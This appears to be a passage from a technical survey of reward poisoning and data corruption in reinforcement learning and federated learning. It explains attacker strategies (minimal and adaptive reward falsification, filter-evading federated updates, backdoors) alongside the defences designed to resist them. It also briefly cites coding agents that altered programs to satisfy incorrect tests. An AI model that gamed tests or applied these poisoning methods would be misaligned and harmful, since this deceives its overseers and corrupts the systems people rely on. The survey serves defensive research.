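Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) removed the need to know C in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The method runs several learners side by side, each with a different assumption about C, and balances how much it uses each one according to its performance. The regret is of order √T + C, ignoring the dependence on S, A and H. The theorem assumes that the honest environment never changes, that one policy is best from every starting state, and that the attacker plans each episode's corruption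 using only earlier episodes.

This seems to contradict another result from Wu and colleagues. They proved that, when C is unknown, any bound of the form √T + T^α C^β must satisfy α + β/2 ≥ 1, but √T + C has α = 0 and β = 1, which gives only 1/2. The two results probably assume different attackers. The condition allows terms such as C² and C√T, which also appear when the attacker sees the action first.

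These theorems assume a fixed environment, which matters for military use. If an enemy changes tactics, the rewards really do change, but under these theorems the change would count as corruption. It uses up the same budget as poisoned data, and regret is still measured against the policy that was best before the change.

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves similar results for agents that learn to predict how their environment responds. In one case, the performance lost to corruption is of order CHd, where d measures the complexity of the prediction problem, and a lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. If C is unknown, the designer again has to choose a tolerance.

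### When a fixed share of the data is false

If an attacker corrupts 1 per cent of episodes indefinitely, C grows in proportion to T, so even a bound of √T + C allows a steady loss per episode, however long training lasts.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, studied an attacker who knows the environment and the algorithm, watches every step, and in a share ε of the episodes can replace the reward and the next state with anything. For any algorithm there is an environment in which it has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to get within ε/(2(1 − γ)) of the best return. Collecting more data doesn't remove this limit. The average true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the shortfall is ε/2 of that maximum. An attacker who corrupts 1 per cent of episodes can therefore leave the learner short of the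 best return by half a per cent of the maximum.

The proof uses two environments that require different policies. An attacker who corrupts a share ε of the episodes can make either environment look like the other, so the learner must do badly in at least one.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that natural policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly, gets within order √ε of the best return if the false rewards stay within fixed limits. Their filtered version allows false rewards of any size and doesn't need ε as an input, but its guarantee weakens to order ε^(1/4). At ε = 1 per cent, the two guarantees are of order 0.1 and 0.32, far above the lower bound of order 0.01. The proofs assume that action values depend linearly on known features. A neural-network version performed well on simulated robots, but no theorem covers it.

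False rewards of unlimited size are easier to handle if the learner knows the range of honest rewards. Wei and colleagues point out that the learner can replace any reward outside that range with the nearest value inside it. If honest rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who reports 1,000 then achieves no more than one who reports 1.

### Tasks that resist poisoning

A lower bound proves that some vulnerable task exists, but a designer needs to check a particular task. The 2026 test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, introduced in the first section, determines whether a task is vulnerable to falsified rewards when its rewards and transitions depend linearly on features.

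The test searches for false reward weights that satisfy three conditions. In every state the attacker's target policy visits, the target action must have a value at least ε higher than that of any other action. The target action's own reward must stay the same, so that the attacker changes nothing when the learner takes that action. The weights must also stay within a size limit. If the largest achievable ε is positive, an attacker can succeed against any learner with sublinear regret while keeping the growth of the total change to the rewards slower than that of the number of episodes. Otherwise, at least one standard learner resists all such attacks.

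An example with one state and two features shows why an attacker cannot easily make a learner choose some actions. Suppose actions X, Y and Z have features (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the true weights are (0.8, 0.4), so the rewards are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Y's reward is always the average of the other two, so no choice of weights can make Y better than both. An attacker who wants the learner to choose Y therefore cannot succeed with only a small amount of corruption.

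If the designer removes Z, the attack becomes possible. Weights of (0.3, 0.9) leave Y at 0.6 and make X appear to yield 0.3. Including Z therefore protects the learner, but only against this target. With all three actions available, the attacker can still make Z look best with weights of (0.2, 0.4), and Z is worse for the learner than Y. A designer would need to test every policy an attacker might target.

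Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. The approximations varied between training runs, so the same task could be classed as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. For each task, they collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust approximations and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. They measured whether the attacker's total changes levelled off and whether the learner adopted the attacker's policy.

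| Task | Vulnerable: changes levelled off | Vulnerable: policy adopted | Robust: changes did not level off | Robust: policy not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (a running robot) | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test was better at recognising vulnerable cases than robust ones. In Mountain Car, the learner adopted the attacker's policy in 12 per cent of the cases the test had classed as robust, so a designer should not rely on a robust result alone.

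The attacker doesn't need to know the environment in advance. In a black-box version of the attack, the attacker first learns enough about the task while steering the learner, then applies fixed penalties whenever the learner departs from the behavior the attacker wants. Under several further conditions, the total attack cost grows with T^(3/4).

### Reasoning back from the poisoned rewards

Some defences rely on knowledge of how the attacker works rather than a limit on the attacker's budget. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows the whole environment and makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts a target policy ahead of every alternative by a set margin. The learner sees only the poisoned rewards. It works out which true rewards could have led to them, then chooses the policy with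 the best worst-case performance across those possibilities.

Suppose three actions have true rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker wants the second to appear best by a margin of 0.1. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, lowers the first reward by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25, so the learner receives 0.65, 0.75 and 0.2.

In the poisoned rewards, the first action is exactly 0.1 behind the second, which is the gap a minimal attack would leave. A learner that is given this margin can infer that the true rewards of the two could be 0.65 + α and 0.75 − α, for any α from zero upwards. The third action is much further behind, so the attacker had no reason to change its reward. If the learner picks each of the first two actions half the time, it earns 0.70 on average, whatever α is. Always picking the second action, which has the highest poisoned reward, would earn only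 0.5.

In the general theorem, the defended policy's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards. This holds when there are finitely many states and actions, the transitions are known, every state is reachable under every policy, and the learner knows the margin or uses an upper limit on it. Banihashem and colleagues identify conditions under which, in the worst case, the defended policy does worse than the one the attacker wanted, so the theorem does not ensure that the defence always helps.

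In an example with a chain of four states, under the true rewards, the best policy scores 0.34 and the attacker's target policy scores −0.42. (The paper's caption appears to swap the target policy's true and poisoned scores.) The defended policy scores 0.03, recovering more than half of the loss, even though the learner assumed a margin of up to 0.2 when the real one was 0.1.

The defence can reduce performance when there is no attack. If 0.65 and 0.75 had been the true rewards, the same learner would still have divided its choices equally and lost 0.05. The defence also depends heavily on the attacker making the smallest possible change. An attacker who lowered the first action's reward to 0.60 would leave a gap of 0.15. A learner that expected a margin of at most 0.1 would not detect the attack and would choose the attacker's action every time.

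*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies an attacker who can change the margin from round to round. The attacker has no budget limit and, after each round, sees the defender's policy and how the defender chooses it. The defender tries different assumptions about the margin, treating each as an action in a bandit problem. With D possible assumptions, the defender's regret over T rounds is at most of order √(TD log D), and no method can improve on order √(TD) in general. For 20 assumptions and 10,000 rounds, the upper bound is about 770, ignoring constants.

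This regret compares the defender with the same defence using the best fixed assumption, not with the best policy. The defender must also learn after each round how well its policy actually performed, so it needs at least one measurement that the attacker cannot falsify. The bounds improve if the true rewards vary randomly around a fixed average, but then the defender must see all the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round.

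Nika and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task with nine states and two actions. The attacker's target policy scored −0.26 and the best policy 0.45. An undefended learner and one that always assumed a margin of 0.5 kept losing at a steady rate. Another learner ignored the poisoned rewards and judged policies only by their true scores, but with 512 policies to compare, it improved only late in the run. The proposed method settled much sooner, with 20 assumptions to compare.

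An attacker who can adapt only the margin is limited, because the defender still knows how the attacker turns a margin into false rewards. The same paper proves that if an attacker can switch between two attack methods, a defender who doesn't know which is in use can have regret that grows in proportion to T. It leaves open the Stackelberg version, in which the attacker sees the defender's assumption before choosing the margin.

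### Deep networks and votes

Few of these theorems apply to the systems in the earlier sections. The defender of the 32-node network observed 80 bits, which allow about 10²⁴ states. Even if most of those states never occur, a bound that multiplies C by the number of states and actions is useless at that scale. The attacker also falsified the report at every step, so a bound that grows with C would not limit the loss anyway. The bounds in the linear theorems don't depend on the number of states, but they require features that fit the environment, and a deep network has to learn its features from the poisoned data. Wei and colleagues extend their approach to a broader class of learners, but they give no efficient way to compute the result.

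Splitting the data and letting several policies vote gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the learner works. A fixed rule uses the contents of each recorded episode to assign it to one group. The designer trains a separate policy on each group, and the policies vote on which action to take in every state. A poisoned episode can affect only the policy trained on its group, however extreme the false data is.

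Suppose 25 policies vote on whether to isolate a machine, with 16 in favour and 9 against. An attacker who poisons three episodes in three different groups could change the vote to 13 against 12, which would leave the decision unchanged. Poisoning a fourth episode in another group could reverse it. The decision is therefore certain to survive any changes to three episodes, and establishing this doesn't require guessing how many episodes the attacker can poison. In general, the number of tolerated episodes is half the winner's lead, rounded down, or one fewer if that many changes would produce a tie that goes to the other side.

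Even a unanimous vote of 25 policies tolerates only 12 poisoned episodes. If the recordings contain 10,000 episodes, that is 0.12 per cent, and the 16–9 vote tolerates 0.03 per cent. More groups could raise the limit, but going from 25 groups to 250 would cut each policy's training data from about 400 episodes to about 40, which may be too few for it to perform well even without an attack.

A certificate for one decision doesn't cover a whole task, because an attacker who reverses the vote in one closely divided state may send the agent to states it wouldn't otherwise visit. So in addition to certifying individual actions, COPA, a 2022 method for policies trained on stored data, computes a lower bound on total reward by following the paths an attacker could cause the agent to take.

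The guarantee holds only while the groups stay separate. When a defender keeps learning after deployment, its votes determine what data it collects next, so one poisoned episode can eventually affect every group's data.

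## An agent trained in advance against reward poisoners

Mathematicians designed the robust algorithms in the previous section by hand, so that they could prove how much damage a poisoner can do. A designer can instead use adversarial training, in which an agent trains against simulated poisoners and learns for itself how to handle false rewards. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, applied this method to an agent that keeps learning after training ends. The agent lost far less reward than the hand-designed algorithms against the kind of attacker it had trained on, but did little better than an undefended agent against another kind.

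### Learning with fixed weights

The agent is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. An ordinary deep reinforcement learning agent learns by changing its weights, the numbers inside the network. With in-context reinforcement learning, the weights stay fixed once the agent is in use, and the agent learns a new task from its input, which includes a history of its earlier actions and their rewards. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) writes the policy as π(a | o, C), where a is the action, o is the current observation and C is the history, or context. The agent's behaviour changes as C grows.

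Sasnauskas and colleagues started from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Lee and colleagues generated many random tasks, recorded a history of actions and rewards in each, and labelled every history with the task's best action. The transformer learned to predict the label from the history.

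In a new task, the DPT starts with an empty history and estimates how likely each action is to be the best. It picks an action at random with those probabilities, adds the result to its history and repeats. Early on, the probabilities are spread out, so the DPT explores. In bandit problems with five actions, it matched two classical algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), although nobody had trained it to explore. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, given the rewards so far. UCB chooses the action whose average reward could plausibly be the highest.

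False rewards in a DPT's history mislead it directly, so fixing its weights, which would protect an ordinary agent from poisoning, doesn't protect a DPT. Clearing the history would remove the poison, but also everything the agent had learned about the task.

Sasnauskas and colleagues assume that the defender controls the training of the weights and that the attacker can falsify rewards only while the agent is in use. The study therefore excludes backdoors planted during training. The agent never learns whether an attacker is present.

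### What each side optimises

At each step, the attacker gets to falsify the reward with probability ε, which is 0.4 in the main tests. It sees the action and the true reward first. The simplest attacker in the bandit problem has one fixed number for each of the five actions, and adds that number to the reward whenever it can. If φ is the list of these numbers, the attacker maximises

−(expected total true reward) − λ max(0, ‖φ‖ − B)

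‖φ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in φ, B is the corruption budget and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. A similar penalty limits how much the false rewards vary. The main tests use B = 3 and λ = 10. Exceeding the budget by 0.2 therefore lowers the attacker's score by 2, so the attacker gains only if the agent loses more than 2 additional units of reward.

The agent's objective is to maximise the expected total true reward while its history contains the false ones. It cannot see the true rewards, so in practice it trains on a substitute, which is to minimise

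−log π(a* | D†)

where a* is the truly best action and D† is the poisoned history. An agent that gives the best action a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11.

Sasnauskas and colleagues seek an equilibrium between the agent and its attackers, like the one in the frequency game between a radar and a jammer. They approximate it by training both sides together, but leave open whether the training converges.

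A budget of 3 lets an attacker reverse any ranking of the actions. The attacker could subtract 2.1 from the best action's rewards and add 2.1 to another's, for a ‖φ‖ of 2.97. Applied at 40 per cent of steps, this moves both averages by 0.84, which is enough because the true averages all lie between 0 and 1. The theorems in the previous section guarantee little at this level of corruption. Sasnauskas and colleagues put the total corruption at about 120 units in 500 steps, so with five actions a regret bound of order AC is about 600, more than the agent could lose.

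But large changes to rewards are easy to recognise. Unpoisoned rewards in this problem have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a shift of 2.1 moves a reward by seven standard deviations. An agent that has learned what unpoisoned rewards look like could disregard most of the poisoned ones.

### The training loop

The defended agent is called AT-DPT, for Adversarially Trained DPT. Its training in the bandit problem goes as follows:

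1. Train a DPT on honest histories, as Lee and colleagues did.
2. Draw 200 tasks at random and create a separate attacker for each.
3. Run the agent for 500 steps in every task while that task's attacker poisons its history. Keep a record of the poisoned rewards for the agent and one of the true rewards for the attacker.
4. Update each attacker with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, so that it favours falsifications that reduced the agent's true reward.
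5. Train the agent to predict each task's best action from the poisoned histories.
6. Return to step 3 with the updated agent and attackers, for 20 rounds in total.

The agent's regret rose sharply in the first few adversarial rounds, then fell as the agent learned to recover. The adversarial rounds took about 25 minutes of computing, after more than three hours of ordinary training.

Sasnauskas and colleagues tested the agent against attackers from a different training run, so it could not succeed by memorising particular attacks. These attackers had trained against another copy of the agent while that copy was still learning, not against the finished agent used in the test.

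### Five actions, 40 per cent of steps poisoned

Regret over 500 steps, averaged over ten runs, was as follows. An agent that chose at random would have a regret of about 167.

| Algorithm | Attackers trained against AT-DPT | Attackers trained against Thompson sampling | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT without the defence | 63.6 | 62.0 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
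| Robust UCB | 86.0 | 82.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 102.9 | 90.4 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 104.1 | 90.6 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |

Against the attackers in the first column, AT-DPT's regret was 62 per cent lower than the undefended DPT's and 72 per cent lower than that of robust UCB, the best of the classical algorithms. The robust classical algorithms performed poorly in their published form, so Sasnauskas and colleagues modified or retuned them for the comparison. Robust Thompson sampling, for example, needs an estimate of the total corruption. It did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling when given the true figure of about 120, and slightly better only when given 0.5.

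Robust UCB discards the highest and lowest rewards for each action and averages the rest. A short calculation shows why this isn't enough when 40 per cent of rewards may be false and the algorithm therefore discards 40 per cent at each end. If the attacker has greatly lowered the best action's rewards, the algorithm discards all the false ones from the bottom. But it also discards the top two thirds of the honest rewards, so the average of what remains is about 0.33 too low. If the attacker has raised another action's rewards, that action's average is about 0.33 too high. The attacker can therefore reverse the ranking of two actions whose true average rewards differ by up to 0.65.

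AT-DPT's advantage shrinks when the attacker poisons fewer steps. In a separate set of tests, its regret at 20 per cent poisoning was 17.5, compared with 34.6 for robust UCB. At 10 per cent, it was 14.1 compared with 18.9.

The defence also coped with a wrong estimate of the attacker's budget. An agent trained for a budget of 1 had a regret of 29.3 against attackers with that budget and 28.5 against attackers with a budget of 3. The larger budget probably helped the attackers so little because larger falsifications are more conspicuous. Regret rose to 34.9 at a budget of 5, but this was a weak test because those attackers did much less damage to Thompson sampling than the ones with a budget of 3, which suggests that their training hadn't finished.

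### Attacks that give away the best action

In another test, the agent chose among ten actions whose rewards depended linearly on two features. At 40 per cent poisoning, AT-DPT's regret was 2.5, compared with 37.5 for a robust classical algorithm designed for such problems and 70.3 for the undefended DPT. Surprisingly, AT-DPT did better under attack than without one, with a regret of 1.4 at 20 per cent poisoning compared with 3.9 without poisoning.

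Sasnauskas and colleagues don't discuss this, but the likely reason is that the attack reveals information about the best action. Each attacker trains on one task, so it learns which action is best there and falsifies that action's rewards in a characteristic way. An agent that has seen many such attacks can identify the best action from the pattern of suspicious rewards. Banihashem and colleagues' defence, described in the previous section, also uses the poisoned rewards to infer the attacker's intentions.

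A random attack contains no such clue. In the linear test, it raised AT-DPT's regret to 4.8 at 20 per cent poisoning. In the five-action problem, AT-DPT's regret was 38.7 under the random attack and 24.2 under the trained attackers, although both had the same budget. Robust UCB, robust Thompson sampling and plain Thompson sampling all did better than AT-DPT under the random attack.

The trained attackers had therefore not found the most damaging attack available. The results for Thompson sampling also suggest this, since attackers trained against it hurt it less than attackers trained against AT-DPT did. A regret of 24.2 is good performance against one set of attackers, but it is not a worst case. Sasnauskas and colleagues argue that at equilibrium no other attack within the budget would make the agent perform worse, but the random attack shows that training had not reached equilibrium.

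Their theoretical argument has another gap. They suggest that AT-DPT works like Thompson sampling with its beliefs corrected for the poisoning. This relies on a theorem by Lee and colleagues that a DPT behaves like a generalised form of Thompson sampling if it fits its training distribution exactly. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained DPTs behave this way. In their bandit problems, an ideal learner would ignore the order of its past rewards, yet sorting those rewards changed the DPT's choices at every history length tested. Each test used 5,000 histories, enough to detect small deviations, and one DPT variant failed even though its regret was close to Thompson sampling's.

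Chen and colleagues did not test AT-DPT, so their result weakens the theoretical explanation but does not change the measured regret. The result also suggests that an attacker may gain by choosing when to falsify rewards, if the order of rewards affects the agent's choices.

### An attacker who watches the agent

The attackers so far learn between rounds of training, but within an episode they add the same amount to a given action's reward every time. Sasnauskas and colleagues also built an adaptive attacker, a transformer that reads the agent's past actions and true rewards before choosing each falsification. It can therefore change its attack as the agent responds. They trained one version of AT-DPT against adaptive attackers and another against non-adaptive ones, for 400 rounds, again with 40 per cent of steps poisoned:

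| Algorithm | Adaptive attackers | Non-adaptive attackers | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT trained against non-adaptive attackers | 88.1 | 22.8 | 39.7 | 13.8 |
| AT-DPT trained against adaptive attackers | 37.1 | 38.0 | 41.4 | 21.3 |
| DPT without the defence | 97.9 | 61.6 | 37.3 | 12.1 |
| Robust UCB | 85.1 | 88.4 | 32.0 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 90.2 | 106.3 | 34.1 | 9.1 |

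(The attackers in the first two columns trained against AT-DPT.)

The version trained against non-adaptive attackers lost nearly all its advantage when the attacker could adapt. Its regret of 88.1 was close to that of robust UCB and Thompson sampling, with differences well within the margin of error. Those adaptive attackers had apparently trained alongside the other version of AT-DPT, so attackers trained against this one might have done more damage.

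Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret from 88.1 to 37.1, but raised it from 22.8 to 38.0 against non-adaptive attackers and from 13.8 to 21.3 with no attacker. Sasnauskas and colleagues call the difference against non-adaptive attackers quite small, although it is an increase of two thirds. With no attacker, the trained agent's regret was more than twice that of Thompson sampling. The increase with no attacker is uncertain because the runs varied widely, and the 95 per cent interval for the 21.3 extends from about 12 to 30.

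Adaptive attackers who falsified only 10 per cent of rewards caused Thompson sampling a regret of about 103, roughly what non-adaptive attackers achieved by falsifying 40 per cent. At the 10 per cent rate, AT-DPT's regret was 44.6 after training against non-adaptive attackers and 21.5 after training against adaptive ones.

### A grid and a 3D room

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested AT-DPT on a five-by-five grid with two hidden goals, one worth 1 point per step and the other 2. Each episode has 200 steps. The attacker can raise or lower a cell's reward by 1, or leave it unchanged.

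In one training run, the attacker raised the reward at the better goal from 2 to 3. This should have made the goal more attractive, but the agent had never seen a reward of 3 in its earlier training, and it settled at a low-reward cell. After the next round of training, the agent ignored the change.

When attackers trained against AT-DPT poisoned 40 per cent of steps, AT-DPT scored 242 points, the undefended DPT 216 and Q-learning 198. Natural policy gradient, for which Zhang and colleagues proved a guarantee, scored 237, so AT-DPT's lead over it is within the margin of error. With no attack, AT-DPT scored 267, about 13 per cent less than the undefended DPT's 307.

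At 10 per cent poisoning, Q-learning scored higher, with 280 points against 270. Small differences mean little here, because Q-learning's score without an attack varied from 226 to 266 between sets of tests. The attackers aimed at Q-learning and natural policy gradient also had only 5 rounds of training, compared with 300 for the others.

In the other test, the agent moved through a simulated 3D room, which it saw as small images. It had to find which of four coloured boxes gave a reward. At 40 per cent poisoning, AT-DPT scored 105, the undefended DPT scored 81, and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 84. But PPO led at 10 per cent poisoning, with 118 against 111, and also when there was no attack.

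AT-DPT does have a practical advantage that these scores don't reflect. Sasnauskas and colleagues let the classical algorithms practise for 100 episodes in each task before measuring their performance, while AT-DPT learned the task within a single episode. A defender that must adapt during an attack may not have time for 100 episodes.

### Knowing the right answer in training

Training AT-DPT requires labelling each task with its best action. In the bandit problem, the researchers set the average rewards themselves, so they knew which action was best. When they replaced 30 per cent of the labels with the second-best action, regret rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without one. On the grid, the same share of wrong labels reduced the score under attack from 242 to 179, below that of the undefended DPT.

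Nobody has a list of correct actions for a company network under attack. Lee and colleagues found that a DPT could learn almost as well from the choices of another trained agent, but Sasnauskas and colleagues warn that a good enough agent may not exist when there is an adversary. They suggest using recorded histories with simulated attacks, but this would still require near-optimal actions.

The training tasks must also resemble the real ones. AT-DPT can dismiss an implausible reward because it has learned what rewards are normally like, so it could wrongly dismiss genuine rewards if conditions change and make them unusual. Run and Ding point out that even unpoisoned entries in an agent's history can become misleading when its environment changes, and they list poisoned histories among the problems that still need research.

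Language models that act as agents have a similar weakness because they also respond to feedback in their input. *COBALT* (2026) studies models that write programs and receive results from incorrect tests. Even recent models sometimes changed their programs to satisfy these tests, and training on such examples only partly fixed the problem.

### Choosing the attackers

AT-DPT trained against 200 attackers that all used versions of one strategy, adding fixed amounts to the rewards. The agent learned to handle attackers of this type that came from other training runs, including those aimed at other algorithms, but not attackers who changed their behaviour during an episode.

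The strength of the training attackers also matters. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained another agent on random attacks. Under attackers aimed at the undefended DPT, its regret was about 40, compared with about 25 for AT-DPT and 59 for the DPT itself. The agent wasn't the best even against random attacks. At 20 per cent poisoning, its regret under a random attack was 21.0, compared with 15.1 for robust UCB. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that attacks of fixed strength are often either too destructive or too weak to train on. Adjusting the strength during training made its agents robust to a wide range of attacks while preserving their performance without attacks.

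Some loss of performance without an attacker may be unavoidable. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves, for a simple classification problem, that transformers trained on attacks become, under mild conditions, less accurate on ordinary data, and that they need more examples to make robust predictions. More data doesn't always help. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), a longer history protected transformers when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not when it could alter a fixed proportion, as AT-DPT's attackers do.

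Whether to prepare for adaptive attackers depends on how likely they are. On average in the adaptive tests, preparing for them lowers regret by 51 units if they appear and raises it by 7.5 if nobody attacks. If those are the only two possibilities, preparation is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above about 13 per cent. If an attack is certain but the attacker may not adapt, preparation is worthwhile when the chance of adaptation is above about 23 per cent. An attacker who knows how the defender trained would choose the more damaging attack, which favours the agent trained against adaptive attackers, because its highest regret in any of these tests was 42.6, compared with 88.1 for the other version.

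Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest training against a mix of adaptive and non-adaptive attackers and different rates of poisoning, but they haven't tried it. A mix might still involve a compromise, as it did for the network defender that trained against two kinds of intruder and then lost more points to the direct one. *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* proposes training on varied adversarial versions of the environment instead of optimising for the worst case, partly to avoid making the agent too cautious.

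No matter how the designer chooses the training attackers, a separate test needs new ones optimised against the finished agent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a more demanding standard than the AT-DPT tests. It used 2,328 attackers for each method and environment, and trained the learned ones separately against each finished agent. Its attackers do not poison rewards, but the same procedure would work for AT-DPT if the tester froze the agent's weights and then trained adaptive attackers against it until they stopped improving.

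## A defender of shared model training that adjusts to its attackers

AT-DPT learned to handle one style of attack and did badly when attackers changed their behaviour. Researchers at New York University and Tulane University instead trained a defender against several kinds of simulated attacker, and it keeps adjusting once a real attack is under way. It protects shared model training, where the attackers are among the participants.

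### Many participants, one model

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one model together without handing over their data. Several bases might train a shared intrusion detector this way if they could not pool their network traffic. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client improves the model on its own data and returns an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates and changes the model:

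w ← w − η Aggr(g₁, g₂, …)

Here w is the list of parameters, η is the learning rate, g₁, g₂ and so on are the updates, and Aggr is the rule for combining them. The simplest rule is an average.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that federated training depends on a large fleet of unreliable devices whose data nobody can inspect, which gives attackers new ways to interfere. A hostile client can send the server any update it likes, without having to falsify its data.

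The shared model can also be a policy that agents learn together. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) found that filters designed for this setting failed against a new attack.

### Why fixed filters fail

A trimmed average discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Suppose ten clients propose changes to one parameter. Eight are honest and propose 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0. Two are hostile and send −50. The plain average of all ten is −9.2. If the server discards the two lowest and two highest values, the average is 0.9, close to the honest clients' average.

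An attacker who knows the filter could send 0.5 instead of −50. The trimmed average would still be 0.9, but the false values would no longer stand out. The attacker also gains when honest clients disagree more, as they do when their data differ. If the honest values were −3, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, they would still average 1.0, but two hostile clients each sending −4 would bring the trimmed average down to 0, and the model would not improve.

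The attacker can also wait for a round in which the server picks more hostile clients than the filter can discard. If 20 of 100 clients are hostile and the server picks ten at random, three or more will be hostile in about 32 per cent of rounds. If a third hostile client replaces one of the honest clients that proposed 1.0 in the first example, and all three send −50, the trimmed average is −7.6.

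A norm limit, which shrinks any update above a set overall size, would help here. With a limit of 1.5, the hostile clients could send no less than −1.5, and the trimmed average would be 0.48. But a tight limit also shrinks honest updates. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tried several limits against a backdoor attack on an image classifier in *Meta Stackelberg Game*. Tightening the limit from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced the backdoor's success rate from almost 100 to 44 per cent, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 63 to 36 per cent.

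*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that attacks tailored to individual filters broke every filter tested. The attacker may not need inside information. In *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), the attacker examines each new shared model to estimate whether the server accepted the last false update, then adjusts the next update to stay within the accepted range.

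### Filters that a learning agent sets

Li and colleagues kept the familiar filters but let a reinforcement learning agent on the server choose their settings in every round. The agent's state is the current shared model, represented only by the model's last two hidden layers because the whole model would be too large to learn from.

The defender's action consists of three numbers: the norm limit, the share of values to trim, and the strength of a clean-up that the server applies to the finished model. The clean-up either limits how strongly neurons can respond or removes suspicious ones, and it can remove a backdoor that got past the other filters.

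The agent's reward in each round is

r = −F(h(w))

where h(w) is the model after clean-up and F is its average error, or loss, on the clients' data. The server cleans only a copy of the model to calculate this reward, so the clean-up doesn't disturb training. Clients receive a cleaned model at the end, or earlier if they leave.

As written, this reward barely increases when the agent removes a backdoor, because a well-made backdoor hardly changes the loss on ordinary data. In practice, the server also scores the model on images containing simulated triggers.

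### A game against an unknown opponent

The server has to commit to a policy before it knows who will attack, so Li and colleagues treat it as the leader in a Stackelberg game. The follower is the attacker, who controls the updates of all the hostile clients. An attacker's type covers its aim, its method and details such as the trigger it plants. The game is Bayesian because the server doesn't know the attacker's type but assigns a probability to each possible one.

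If θ stands for the server's policy and ξ for the attacker's type, the usual solution is the θ that maximises

E[J(θ, φ*(θ, ξ), ξ)]

J is the server's total discounted reward, φ* is type ξ's best attack on policy θ, and E is the average over types. This solution is optimized for the average attacker and then stays fixed.

An invented example shows how a fixed filter setting can do worse than one that adjusts to the attacker. Suppose one setting scores 0.7 against an attacker who degrades the model and 0.2 against one who plants a backdoor, while another scores 0.5 and 0.6. If both attackers are equally likely, the second setting is the better fixed choice, with an average of 0.55. A server that could recognise its attacker and switch settings would average 0.65.

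A defender can work out which type of attacker it faces by updating the probability of each type as evidence arrives. If the two types are equally likely at first and the server sees an update that a backdoor attacker is three times as likely to send as the other type, the probability of a backdoor attacker rises to 75 per cent. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) proposes a defender that revises its beliefs this way after each detection result. Pan, Li and colleagues argue in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) that the calculation soon becomes intractable when the state is a neural network with a vast number of possible values.

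Their alternative, the meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, leaves out explicit beliefs. The server looks for a starting policy that performs well after a little practice against whichever attacker it faces. In the formula, θ + ηĝ replaces θ, where ĝ is the direction of improvement the server estimates from recent experience and η is now the size of the step. The attacker responds to the adjusted policy, so the server prepares for opponents who anticipate its adjustment.

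### Practice against simulated attackers

The server finds its starting policy in a simulation with ten clients. Some of the simulated attackers are reinforcement learning agents themselves, which choose false updates for their long-term effect. Pre-training repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Draw ten attackers at random from the set of known types.
2. For each attacker, adjust a copy of the server's current starting policy.
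3. Train the attacker against that adjusted copy.
4. Train the copy against the improved attacker.
5. Move the starting policy towards the average of the ten copies.

The real run has 100 clients. The server keeps updating its policy for the first 50 rounds in one set of experiments and the first 100 in another. Li and colleagues expect these updates to cause little delay, because servers in real systems often wait up to ten minutes for clients to respond.

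### What the convergence theorem promises

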